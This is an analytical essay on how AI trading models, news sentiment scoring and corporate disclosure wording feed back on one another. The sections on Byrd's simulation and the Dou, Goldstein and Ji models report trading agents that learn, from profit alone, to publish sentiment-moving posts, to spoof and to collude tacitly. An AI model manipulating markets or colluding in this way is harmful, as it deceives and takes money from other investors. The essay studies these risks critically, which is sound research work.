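Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked a forecast over a period when many traders were gaining access to similar ones. In the October 2025 version of their paper, GPT-4 judges whether headlines are good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. The sample has 159,137 observations on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

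The main strategy buys shares with good overnight news when the market opens, bets against those with bad news, and closes both positions at the end of the day. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 0.34% a day, or about 700% over the whole period. With costs of 0.1% per round trip, the total falls to a little over 100%, and with costs of 0.2% the strategy is unprofitable. A firm whose own orders moved prices enough to cost it 0.2% per round trip would therefore make no profit.

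The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return relative to the volatility of that return) fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang used the same frozen version of GPT-4 throughout, so a change in the model can't explain the decline. They suggest that as more traders used language models to read the news, prices moved closer to their new levels before the strategy could trade.

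They call this evidence suggestive because they observe the date but not who was using a language model. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 came before the public could use it. The 6.54 also covers only one quarter, and a Sharpe ratio measured over one quarter has a standard error of about 2. The later drop from 3.68 to 1.22 fits the spread of ChatGPT better, but it is less than 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

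### What happened when ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT outages offer better evidence of causation. They interrupt many traders at once for reasons unrelated to share prices, so they come close to the random variation that Schmitt asks for. They also capture the combined effect of all users, which no firm could measure using its own orders.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and found that US trading volume fell during them. Two articles from their university give different figures for the fall. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%. According to Chong, volume did not drop until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information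 rather than to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares five-minute intervals of trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and volatility by 9%. The part of volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, and the part specific to single companies fell by 12.1%. This would make sense if ChatGPT gives many investors the same view and leads them to trade alike.

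Both studies found that price impact and volatility fell during outages, but they interpret this in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues think there was less informed trading, since orders move prices more when the traders placing them are better informed. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. The other study's explanation is that traders herded less.

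One way to tell overreaction from informed trading is to check whether the price moves last. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted lower prices for some minutes and then a rebound over three to five days, which looks like overreaction. The pattern was weaker during outages. But prices did not reverse this way after heavy retail buying, which fits informed trading better. Neither interpretation explains all the results, and He's data did not include what investors asked ChatGPT or which of them used it.

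These studies establish one part of the feedback loop, that language models affect trading and prices. The outages in the larger study lasted about 100 minutes on average, too short to show whether the changed prices alter what the models later read and recommend.

### Competition or instability

Trading on a signal can create harmless negative feedback, which makes the signal unprofitable without destabilizing the market. Suppose a headline justifies a 2% rise that used to take two days. If faster readers complete the rise in two minutes, the headline no longer predicts the next day's price change, because the price already reflects the news.

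The decay of published return predictors looks much like this, and it can occur without swings or chaos. McLean and Pontiff (2016), whose work Schmitt cites, examined 97 predictors from academic papers. Returns were 26% lower in the years after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. Statistical flukes could explain at most the first drop, so they attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors and traded on them.

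Competition doesn't remove all the profit. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, points to the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, in which nobody would have a reason to pay for information if prices were perfectly efficient. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't.

Competition is a poorer explanation for August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost heavily in the same week. Schmitt treats this as the standard example of similar strategies failing together. Khandani and Lo, who reconstructed the episode, think one or more large funds sold quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those funds then sold to limit their losses. The strategies rebounded within days, so news about the companies probably wasn't the cause. This loop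 ran through prices and risk limits, not sentiment, but it started from the crowding that a popular signal produces. Crowding can therefore erode profits slowly for years and then cause a sudden loss.

Whether more AI trading makes prices more accurate also depends on which mistakes investors are making. Didisheim (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, reports that investors underreact to negative and quantitative news and overreact to ambiguous news that gets a lot of attention. A program that buys on good news and sells on bad news corrects the first mistake but worsens the second. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models a similar trade-off, in which language models add information to trading but also make traders' errors more alike. Among companies more exposed to ChatGPT, the gains in price efficiency peaked about 10.5 months after its launch,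 which is consistent with shared errors eventually outweighing the added information.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look more accurate than it is. *Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre, 2025) models market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Their quotes pull the price towards the dominant model's valuation at a rate ε. If ε is 0.1 per minute, the gap halves about every seven minutes, apart from random moves. If the dominant model values a share at 5% above its fundamental value, the price drifts up towards that valuation and the model appears to have been right.

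Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that a performatively stable strategy exists, meaning one that remains optimal under the market conditions it creates. In their simulations, traders who account for the effect of trading on prices earn more than those who don't. So a forecast that loses accuracy may indicate a healthy market, while one that stays accurate may reflect a self-fulfilling error. Checking whether prices later return to where they started is a better test than accuracy.

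### Detecting drift that a model causes

Many firms run software that raises an alarm when a model's incoming data change, which engineers call concept drift. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two standard detectors on artificial data in which each prediction made similar cases more common. One detector, DDM, looks for a rise in the model's error. It missed the drift in every test because the feedback did not make the model less accurate. The other, ADWIN, monitors the data and caught all but the weakest drift when the deployed model was causing it. But ADWIN raises the same alarm for changes unrelated to the model. It might detect that a news signal is fading, but a trader couldn't tell from the alarm whether other programs or a change in interest rates had caused it.

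Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a method for telling the difference. It divides the cases into groups and assigns each group a prediction by a fixed pattern, regardless of the model's output. It swaps the groups' predictions at regular intervals. If cases become more common in whichever group receives a certain prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. As with the coin toss, this works because the prediction no longer depends on the case.

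The method gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. On real water-quality and loan data with artificial feedback added, it was almost perfect except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud. An outside change that coincides with a swap can also look like feedback, which would be a particular problem in markets, where news arrives constantly.

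The researchers found no real dataset with known feedback on which to test the method. To use it, a trading firm would have to act on deliberately wrong forecasts for some of its trades. It would also have to start early, before the model brings the data to a stable state, because then there is no drift left to detect, although the model still influences the data. In the artificial data, this happened soon enough to make detection noticeably worse when a model that caused drift handled even a quarter of the cases.

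## Company reports written for software that scores their tone

When Luke Ellis was chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, he took coaching to avoid phrases that could move the firm's share price if trading programs picked them up. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; final journal version 2023) cites his case and tests whether US companies in general do something similar. In the feedback loop the paper studies, programs score reports and trade on the scores, companies reword their next reports, and later programs learn from the new wording.

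### Who downloads the reports

US public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Until June 2017 the SEC also released logs of which internet address had downloaded which report, so companies could see who their readers were. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded the filings of more than 50 firms, and they also counted known web crawlers as machines. Their sample has 359,819 filings from 2003 to 2016. Over that period, yearly machine downloads grew from 360,861 to 165 million, and their share of all downloads grew from 39% to 78%.

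A download doesn't prove that anyone traded on the report, but the timing of trades is better evidence. The first profitable trade after a new report came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads of the company's earlier reports. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. But the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million downloads in 13 years, so most of the traffic came from addresses that the researchers did not trace to an investor.

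Most of the study's results are given per standard deviation of expected machine downloads, which Cao and colleagues calculate from a company's reports over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one standard deviation means about six times as many downloads, and was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, a score for features such as tables that software can separate from the text and numbers it can extract. Other downloads, presumably by people, showed no such relationship. Making reports more machine-readable is mostly harmless, since it helps software read them correctly without making the company look any better.

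### The word list of 2011

Changes in tone are harder to attribute to machine readers, because companies whose reports are often read by machines also differ in other ways, such as size. Cao and colleagues therefore needed a scoring method that arrived at a known date. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Until then, researchers had mostly used a general list from Harvard, but almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. The new list became a standard tool for software that scores financial text.

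If companies write for such software, those whose reports get many machine downloads should have cut words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the Harvard list. Cao and colleagues sorted each year's reports into thirds by expected machine downloads and tracked the use of negative words on the new list relative to those on the Harvard list. This relative use moved in parallel in the top and bottom thirds until 2011, after which the top third used relatively fewer of the new list's words. A gap that was already widening before 2011 would have pointed to some other cause.

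They then estimated the size of the change by comparing 2004–2010 with 2012–2016. After 2011, each standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 negative words per 100, from an average of 1.63. In a 30,000-word report, that is about 30 fewer negative words out of 490.

Comparable companies differ by much less than this, because most of the variation in machine downloads is growth over time. The year, company size and other company characteristics together explain 92% of the variation. The remaining difference is typically about a quarter of a standard deviation, which corresponds to seven to nine words in the same report. The effect is therefore statistically well established but small.

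Companies also had less bad news to report after 2011 because they were recovering from the financial crisis, but the estimate hardly changed when Cao and colleagues adjusted for misstated accounts, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives. Differences between companies also suggest that they changed their wording deliberately. Companies about to raise a lot of money changed their wording about a third more than others, though this could be due to chance. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where a misleadingly cheerful report could be costly, changed theirs 40% less.

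### New vocabulary or a brighter tone

A company can improve its score without changing the news by writing that sales "came in below last year's" instead of "declined", which is on the new list. There is some evidence of such substitution. When the test compared each company with itself, negative words on the Harvard list rose by 0.05 per 100 words, more than half as much as words on the new list fell. When it compared companies within an industry, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Many Harvard words are neutral in finance, so the rise doesn't show that companies replaced every negative word with an equally negative one.

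Cao and colleagues also list the words that became rarer after 2011, such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring". These mostly name events, and a company that restates its accounts can't easily call it something else. The list comes from comparing all companies before and after 2011, without separating them by machine readership, so part of the decline may reflect fewer such events.

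Using synonyms is less likely to change the score when software reads whole sentences. Google released BERT, a language model that does this, in 2018. Cao and colleagues used a finance version of BERT to count negative sentences in the part of the annual report where managers discuss results. The SEC's logs had ended by 2018, so the researchers estimated machine readership from the share of each company owned by investors that advertised AI jobs, and from the supply of IT graduates where its investors were based. On both measures, companies with more machine readership cut negative sentences more than other companies did after BERT's release.

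This suggests a change in tone, not just vocabulary, but the test is weaker than the one for 2011. Its data end in 2019 and leave out 2018, so the "after" period is only one year. It also has no second scorer for comparison, as the 2011 test had with the Harvard list. The finance version of BERT dates from 2020, so companies could not have tested their 2019 drafts on it, though they could have used the original BERT.

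Managers' voices show a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues used software to rate the emotion in recordings of 43,462 earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, in which managers presented results to investors. When a company's expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, its managers' voices were rated 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after adjusting for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. The voices were only slightly more excited. The test makes no before-and-after comparison, so it can't rule out that companies with many machine readers have more upbeat managers.

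Controlling one's voice does not necessarily mislead anyone, however. Chicago Booth Review describes research on executives whose shares had recently vested, giving them a strong interest in the share price. The link between vocal delivery and whether earnings would last was strongest among these executives. The researchers concluded that executives may adapt their delivery on purpose, but in this case it carried more information about the company.

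### What the change does to an older model

Suppose a trading firm trained a model on reports from before 2011 and set the line between good and bad tone at the average of 1.63 negative words per 100. A company with slightly disappointing results used to publish reports with 1.68 negative words per 100. It now avoids some of the listed words, so its report on equally disappointing results has 1.58. The model now rates the report's tone as good instead of bad, although the business hasn't changed.

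A count of 1.58 now indicates worse news than it did in the training data. A single word can also become a stronger sign of trouble. If companies write "restatement" only when they can't avoid it, the old model gives the word too little weight. The labels that people attached to single sentences may remain correct, but traders need the relationship between a report's score and the company's prospects, and that relationship drifts.

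Retraining on recent reports easily corrects for a change in tone that all companies share, because the model learns the new average. It works less well when companies change their tone by different amounts. A company that needs to raise money and one that fears lawsuits can then get the same score for different news. The model can correct for this only if it also has data on the companies' motives.

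### Equilibrium or chase

Cao and colleagues add a mathematical model in which a company makes its tone more positive until the extra damage from lawsuits and lost reputation equals the benefit of a higher share price. A company embellishes more when traders give more weight to tone. The model leaves out retraining, but a simple extension can include it.

Suppose companies' true prospects have a variance of 1, and the tone score equals prospects plus embellishment plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Without embellishment, the best forecast of prospects gives the score a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If all companies embellish equally, retraining subtracts the common amount, the weight stays at 0.8, and the loop settles after one round. Companies keep embellishing because the forecast would understate the prospects of any company that stopped.

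Now let companies differ in how much they embellish, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. These differences add noise to the score, and the noise grows with the weight that traders gave it last time:

next weight = 1 / (1.25 + *V* × present weight²).

*V* measures how much companies' motives and costs differ. If *V* is 2, the weight starts at 0.80, moves to 0.40, 0.64, 0.48 and 0.58, and settles at 0.54. Tone is then less informative than before, but still useful. If *V* is 20, the weight moves to 0.07, 0.74, 0.08 and 0.72, and eventually alternates between about 0.71 and 0.09. When traders ignore tone, companies stop embellishing, which makes tone reliable again, so the next model gives it more weight and companies go back to embellishing.

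The swings persist if differences in embellishment make up more than half of the score's variance at the fixed point. The measured effect is only roughly 2% of the variance, since a one-standard-deviation difference in machine readership changed the count of negative words by about 0.15 standard deviations. Companies surely embellish for other reasons too, but on these figures, the swings should die out as a model that uses the 2011 list is retrained.

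If a positive tone had no drawbacks for companies, they could all use it and the score would become useless. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that tone measured with the new list predicted share returns less well after 2011. This is consistent with companies embellishing their tone, but competition among investors could also explain it.

Companies and investors can keep adapting to each other even if their behavior settles under one scoring method, because investors change methods as well as their models' parameters. Companies had adapted to a word list before BERT arrived, and investors now use large language models. Each new scorer responds to different features of a text, so what companies learned about the last one is only partly useful.

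### Reports written with and for language models

Companies can now check how a scorer responds before or soon after they publish. In September 2026, Notified (2026), which sells software to investor-relations departments, announced reports on how AI interprets a company's messages after an earnings call. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to write alternative versions of earnings calls and tests how particular changes in wording would alter analysts' expectations. It notes that managers could use the same method to compare ways of framing a message. With these tools, a company can try different drafts without knowing why one scores better, whereas in 2011 it had to know which words were on the list.

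Language models already write part of what companies publish. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* puts the share at up to 4.5% of new content in 2024, and cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI in their work. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than five million sentences from US companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024, which found that AI-generated text rose 38% after the launch of ChatGPT. A percentage rise requires a starting level above zero, so the study's detector probably also flagged some human-written text from before ChatGPT existed.

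These figures show that companies use language models to write, but not that they tailor their writing to the models that will read it. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, offers more direct evidence about motive. It found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with more to gain from distorting the market's view relied on it less, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues found for companies about to raise money. The positive tone may therefore be the language models' default style rather than a strategy. Either way, an older scoring model would wrongly score the new style as better news.

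Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University thinks the adaptation is deliberate. According to the Center On Executive Compensation, her research describes companies that use AI to write reports for AI to read, making the tone more positive and avoiding words such as "might" and "could", whether or not their performance justifies it. The Center's summary gives no numbers, but Cao and colleagues had already measured an earlier form of this change. They found that after 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with about a tenth fewer such words. Losing these words could be more harmful than losing a few negative adjectives, since companies need them to tell investors when they are unsure.

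Investors are meanwhile looking for what a positive tone leaves out. Researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of earnings calls and asked whether executives' comments were usual or unusual (Fortune, 2024). The model most often flagged long answers and long discussions of non-financial topics, which are common ways to avoid bad news. Managers who learn of this can give shorter answers, which would make the flag less useful. It is much harder to adapt to a scorer that compares their words with the company's later results, because they would have to change the results.

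## A simulated trading agent that learned to influence sentiment with its posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading program could learn from its own profits how to influence a sentiment score. Unlike managers who reword a report knowing that software will score it, the program had no information that the score existed. It traded in a simulated stock market and could publish posts that another program read. It earned about 50% more with posts than without them, but the experiment was small and chance could explain the difference.

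### The simulated market

Byrd's market replays the complete record of Nasdaq orders from five days for eight companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, and for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500. A simulated exchange matches these old orders with each other and with new orders from Byrd's programs, so the programs' orders affect prices. But the old orders arrive as they did on the original day, whatever the programs do.

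The posts are artificial because Byrd wanted to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud. About 100 times a minute, the system picks a real order at random and passes the ten orders before it to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The model writes a post in the voice of an analyst or a day trader. For the day trader, the prompt sets the post's mood according to whether the next order was to buy or to sell, so the feed contains some information about real trading.

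About once a minute, a sentiment trader reads a random sample of recent posts. RoBERTa, an enhanced version of BERT, labels each post positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The trader follows a fixed rule, which is to add up the confidences for each label and act on the label with the highest total. For example, two positive posts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 outweigh one negative post with 0.95, so the trader buys, but a second negative post with 0.8 would make it sell instead.

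### Two outputs and one reward

The program that publishes posts uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. This learning trader acts about every 30 seconds. Its inputs are its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book (the list of current offers to buy and sell), but not the feed.

Each time the agent acts, it outputs two numbers. The first, between −2 and 2, is the number of shares to buy or sell, in thousands, although the agent can never own or owe more than 1,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, is the mood of a post. The system translates this number into words such as "extremely negative" and prompts Llama to write as an opinionated stock analyst who feels that way about the share. Llama also receives the latest orders and adds information about the company from its training. After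 one very positive output, Llama wrote that Apple was about to experience a "MAJOR MOONSHOT".

The reward is the percentage change in the value of the learning trader's portfolio since its last action. It can train the mood output even though posts aren't part of its formula. The learning trader contains an actor network, which chooses the outputs, and critic networks, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation and pair of outputs. Training adjusts the actor towards outputs with high estimated reward, and random noise makes the program try variations.

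Suppose the learning trader owns 1,000 shares and the noise makes its next post more cheerful. If the sentiment trader then buys and the price rises by one cent, the portfolio gains $10. The critics raise their estimate for cheerful posts in this situation, and the actor produces them more often. When the learning trader has bet on a fall, the same process favours gloomy posts. The critics also count later rewards, discounted by 1% per action, so a gain two minutes after the post still counts for 96% of its value.

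For this mechanism to work, the agent needs enough experience to separate the effect of its posts from everything else that moves the price. Byrd's learning trader trained on only about 600 actions, from five passes through a single hour.

### What happened when it could post

Byrd ran 180 trials in which both programs traded but the learning trader published nothing, and 180 in which its posts entered the feed. Byrd had also tested each program alone.

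| Setting | Learning trader's mean daily profit | Sentiment trader's mean daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each program alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both programs, no posts from the learning trader | $533 | −$17 |
| Both programs, with its posts | $803 | −$20 |

Byrd's text gives $533 for the learning trader alone as well, but the results for the nine securities average $518. With posts, the learning trader's profit rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Alphabet and Palantir. The sentiment trader's loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learning trader used its posts to make the sentiment trader buy and sell at times that benefited the learning trader.

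The results vary too much from trial to trial to establish this. The learning trader's profit in a typical security has a standard deviation of nearly $1,900. Even if all the trials were independent, the difference of $270 would have a standard error of almost $200, and posts with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. Gains in seven or more of nine securities would occur by chance 9% of the time. Comparing the trials with posts to the larger set of solo trials gives a somewhat stronger result, $285 with a standard error of about $160, but those two sets also differ in whether the sentiment trader is present.

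The trials also aren't independent, because they reuse the same five days, and many of these shares probably moved together on those days. Comparing each day with and without posts would cancel out some of the variation, but Byrd reports only the totals for each security.

The baseline is also unsteady. When the sentiment trader joined the market, before any posting, the learning trader's mean profit rose from $164 to $826 on Tesla and fell from $837 to $437 on the chipmaker AMD. The sentiment trader is very unlikely to have caused such large changes, because its own results were usually within a few hundred dollars of zero. On Nvidia, the learning trader's median profit was $1,721 when it traded alone, $451 with the sentiment trader present, and $1,724 once it could also post, so the apparent gain from posting only returned the median to about its original level.

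If the posts moved prices, the most profitable trials should have become more profitable, but for seven of the nine securities the best result changed by about 6% or less. For Palantir it was exactly $690 both times, which is what a trader would earn by holding the maximum of 1,000 shares while the price moved 69 cents. Most of the improvement came from fewer bad trials, perhaps because more training runs happened to settle on the right direction to trade for that hour.

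It is also unclear where the extra profit came from. The sentiment trader's additional loss was only $2.45, with a standard error of about $14, so most of the $270 must have come from the replayed historical orders. In principle, the sentiment trader's purchases could have raised the price at which the learning trader sold to others. But the sentiment trader probably placed small orders, since its results varied only about a fourteenth as much as the learning trader's, and the replayed orders would have tended to pull the price back.

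Byrd doesn't report whether the learning trader's posts were more cheerful when it owned shares. This would be easy to check, because its holdings are one of its inputs. A researcher could show the trained program the same order book twice, once when it owns 1,000 shares and once when it owes 1,000, and compare the moods it chooses. A useful control would be to publish posts with random moods. If profits rose just as much, the learning trader's choice of mood could not explain the increase.

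All the results with posts come from the hour the learning trader trained on. When Byrd tested it alone on a later half hour of the same day, its average profit fell from $518 to $20, so most of what it had learned was specific to the training hour. A habit of influencing the sentiment trader might carry over better, because the sentiment trader follows the same rule all day, but Byrd did not test this.

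### A reader that learns to distrust the feed

The sentiment trader keeps following the feed no matter how much it loses. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that learns when posts are useful, and then measuring how much manipulation it takes before that program ignores the feed.

An invented example shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose honest posts predict the direction of the price 55% of the time and manipulative ones 40%. If a share *m* of the posts is manipulative, the feed is right 55 − 15*m* percent of the time. When a third of the posts are manipulative, the feed is right only 50% of the time and is worthless. If the reader must be right 52% of the time to cover trading costs, it should stop using the feed when a fifth of the posts are manipulative.

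The learning trader published about two posts a minute, while other accounts published roughly 100. If the sentiment trader sampled them all equally, only about 2% of what it read came from the learning trader, and in this example that would reduce the feed's accuracy from 55% to 54.7%. A reader would hardly notice the drop, but posts that rare would also seldom change its decision. In Byrd's results, the sentiment trader was already losing $17 on average before the learning trader posted anything, so a program that could learn might have stopped using the feed even without manipulation.

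A reader that can tell accounts apart can discount the misleading account or trade against it, which is better than ignoring the whole feed. If the reader trades against it, the learning trader's cheerful posts would lower the value of its own shares, and it would learn from the same reward to stop posting them. This feedback is negative because successful manipulation reduces the influence of later posts. An account could keep its influence by being honest most of the time and misleading readers only when it had a lot to gain, though a program would probably need far more than 600 actions to learn this.

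### Speculators that plan a bubble

A sentiment trader can be exploited even if nobody manipulates the posts it reads. In *Assessing The Impact of AI Agents Influence on Financial Markets*, an earlier student project that Byrd supervised, Jorgensen scored the sentiment of WallStreetBets posts from the GameStop rally and found that it trailed the price. A program that buys on such a signal is in effect buying because the price has already risen, which makes it what economists call a positive-feedback investor.

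*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a model by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders exploit these investors. A few speculators know the asset's fundamental value (what it is worth apart from the market's mood). The market also contains positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but can trade only limited amounts. Nobody in the model posts anything, so the speculators can influence the others only through the price.

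To see how the scheme makes money, suppose each unit bought raises the price by $1 and each unit sold lowers it by $1. Two speculators buy one unit each at an average cost of $101, moving the price from $100 to $102. Positive-feedback investors then buy half a unit for each dollar of the rise, or one unit in total, which raises the price to $103. The speculators sell their two units together at an average of $102, making $1 each and lowering the price to $101. If the positive-feedback investors later sell too, they lose $2 in total, which equals the speculators' combined profit.

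Without the positive-feedback investors, the speculators would have sold at the same average price they paid. With trading costs of $0.20 per unit bought and resold, the scheme is profitable only if those investors buy more than a tenth of a unit for each dollar the price rises. Arbitrageurs who sell during the rise raise this threshold. In Dou's simulations, too, the speculators converge on this scheme when feedback trading is strong. They can also use it in reverse, pushing the price below its fundamental value.

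Coordination is difficult because each speculator would like to sell first. In the example, a speculator who sells one step before the other gets $102.50 and leaves the other with $101.50. The plan that suited both at the start therefore no longer does once the bubble has formed. Dou adds that if no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish a speculator for breaking the pattern.

In the simulations, AI speculators overcome both obstacles without communicating. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that they use Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of the expected payoff of each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the entry part of the way towards the payoff it received. If new experience has a weight of 0.1, an entry of 10 becomes 11 after a payoff of 20. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry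 but sometimes tries another, which it does less often as training continues.

Basic Q-learning, which Goldstein calls reactive, responds only to past results. The speculators that create bubbles use a version with a planning component, which helps them anticipate how their actions will change the situations they face later. When the fundamental value rises, they buy together and push the price above it, then sell until the price returns to it. Speculators with reactive Q-learning don't produce this pattern.

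The reactive version can still learn to collude in a simpler way. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024), speculators learn to trade less aggressively on what they know, which raises all their profits. If there is little random trading by others, they do this with a price trigger. After an unexpected price move, a sign that someone may have broken the pattern, they trade aggressively for a period, which lowers everyone's profits. The speculators that create bubbles combine several rules of this kind.

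When there is a lot of random trading, the same restraint comes from a learning error. If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, it gets a low entry in the table, and the program rarely tries it again, so the entry stays low even if the trade was a good idea. A lucky trade gets a high entry, but the program repeats it until the average corrects the mistake. Over time, the program becomes too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence". Goldstein reports that neither mechanism produces collusion at intermediate levels of random trading.

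These are simulations, and Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which real traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm doesn't change its behavior just because it is in a laboratory. That supports trusting the simulated speculators, but not the simulated market around them. The simulated positive-feedback investors keep buying after prices rise, and Byrd's sentiment trader keeps reading the feed, while real investors may learn from their losses. Many European retail investors also sell when prices rise, which would make a bubble harder to start.

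### Manipulation without an instruction

Neither study instructed its programs to manipulate anyone. Byrd gave the learning trader no goal except reward, and the Wharton speculators pursued their own profits. In both cases, manipulation needs only a way to influence other traders, a reward that rises when they respond, and enough trials to learn the connection. Byrd had already shown in 2022 that a trading program could learn spoofing this way, as the most profitable policy in its simulated market.

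Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades on them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. A pump and dump means making false or exaggerated claims about a security one owns to raise its price before selling. US law prohibits both, and both definitions include the trader's purpose. According to Goldstein, regulators identify collusion between human traders by looking for explicit communication or intent, because they assume people could hardly coordinate without it.

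Such a purpose is hard to find in a system like Byrd's. The learning trader outputs a number and has no information that the number becomes a post. Llama writes the post, but its input doesn't indicate that anyone owns the share. The person who runs the system has asked only for profit. Yet if the system publishes exaggerated praise for a share it owns and then sells it, its conduct looks like a pump and dump.

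The people responsible can still be liable. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, authorities generally have to prove that a defendant meant to deceive investors or was reckless about it. A firm that notices its program praising shares just before selling them, and leaves it running, would find it hard to deny intent or recklessness. A firm that connects a profit-seeking program to a public account without checking what it learns might also be reckless, especially now that researchers have described the risk. A firm that had tested its program and found no such behaviour would have the strongest defence.

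European law depends less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that is likely to give misleading signals about a price, as well as publishing information that the publisher knew or ought to have known was misleading. The "ought to have known" test fits a learning program fairly well, because it depends on what the firm should have checked rather than what the program intended.

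The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous systems could intentionally create crises to increase profits, according to the OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025). The simulations suggest that such systems could also create crises unintentionally. In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Goldstein also thinks regulators may need a different approach to algorithms.

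A rule based only on conduct is hard to apply because a link between positive posts and holdings doesn't prove manipulation. People often praise shares they own because they bought shares they liked. The test with identical order books would be more informative. If the tone of a program's posts changes when only its holdings change, the posts depend on the program's potential profit and not on its assessment of the company. A firm could run this test before launch, or prevent the problem by not using trading profits to train the part that writes posts. Byrd suggests training the program to follow norms about when and what it posts.

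Collusion is harder to regulate through rules on conduct. A regulator could look for price triggers by checking whether bursts of aggressive trading, which act as punishment, follow unexpected price moves. But when programs hold back because of a learning error, there is no punishment to detect, and each program is only trading too cautiously. To prohibit that, a regulator would have to order firms to trade more aggressively or train their programs differently.

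## Language-model traders that read the same commentary

Byrd's market had only one program that read posts. In a real market, thousands of traders could read the same news through a few similar language models and all make the same mistake at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated such markets with language-model agents, which are language models that take actions, in this case placing orders. Adding more of these agents made prices more accurate when their information was sound, and much less accurate when it was misleading.

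### Errors that don't average out

Ross and colleagues split each order into a corrective part and a remainder. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the share's fundamental value and its price, and it pushes the price towards that value. For example, if a share worth $120 trades at $100, a trader that usually buys 1.2 shares per dollar of gap has a corrective part of 24 shares. If it buys 30, the remainder is 6.

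A remainder can be a mistake, but it can also be a sensible response to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, or the result of running out of cash. Remainders affect the market mainly when many traders have similar ones at the same time, because unrelated ones mostly cancel out.

Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ the average correlation between two traders' remainders. We can think of each remainder as a common part, with variance ρσ², plus the trader's own part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². When we average the orders of *N* traders, the common part stays at full size, while the variance of the averaged own parts shrinks to 1/*N* of its value:

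variance of the average remainder = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *N*.

The first term sets a floor on the variance, however many traders there are. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
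| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

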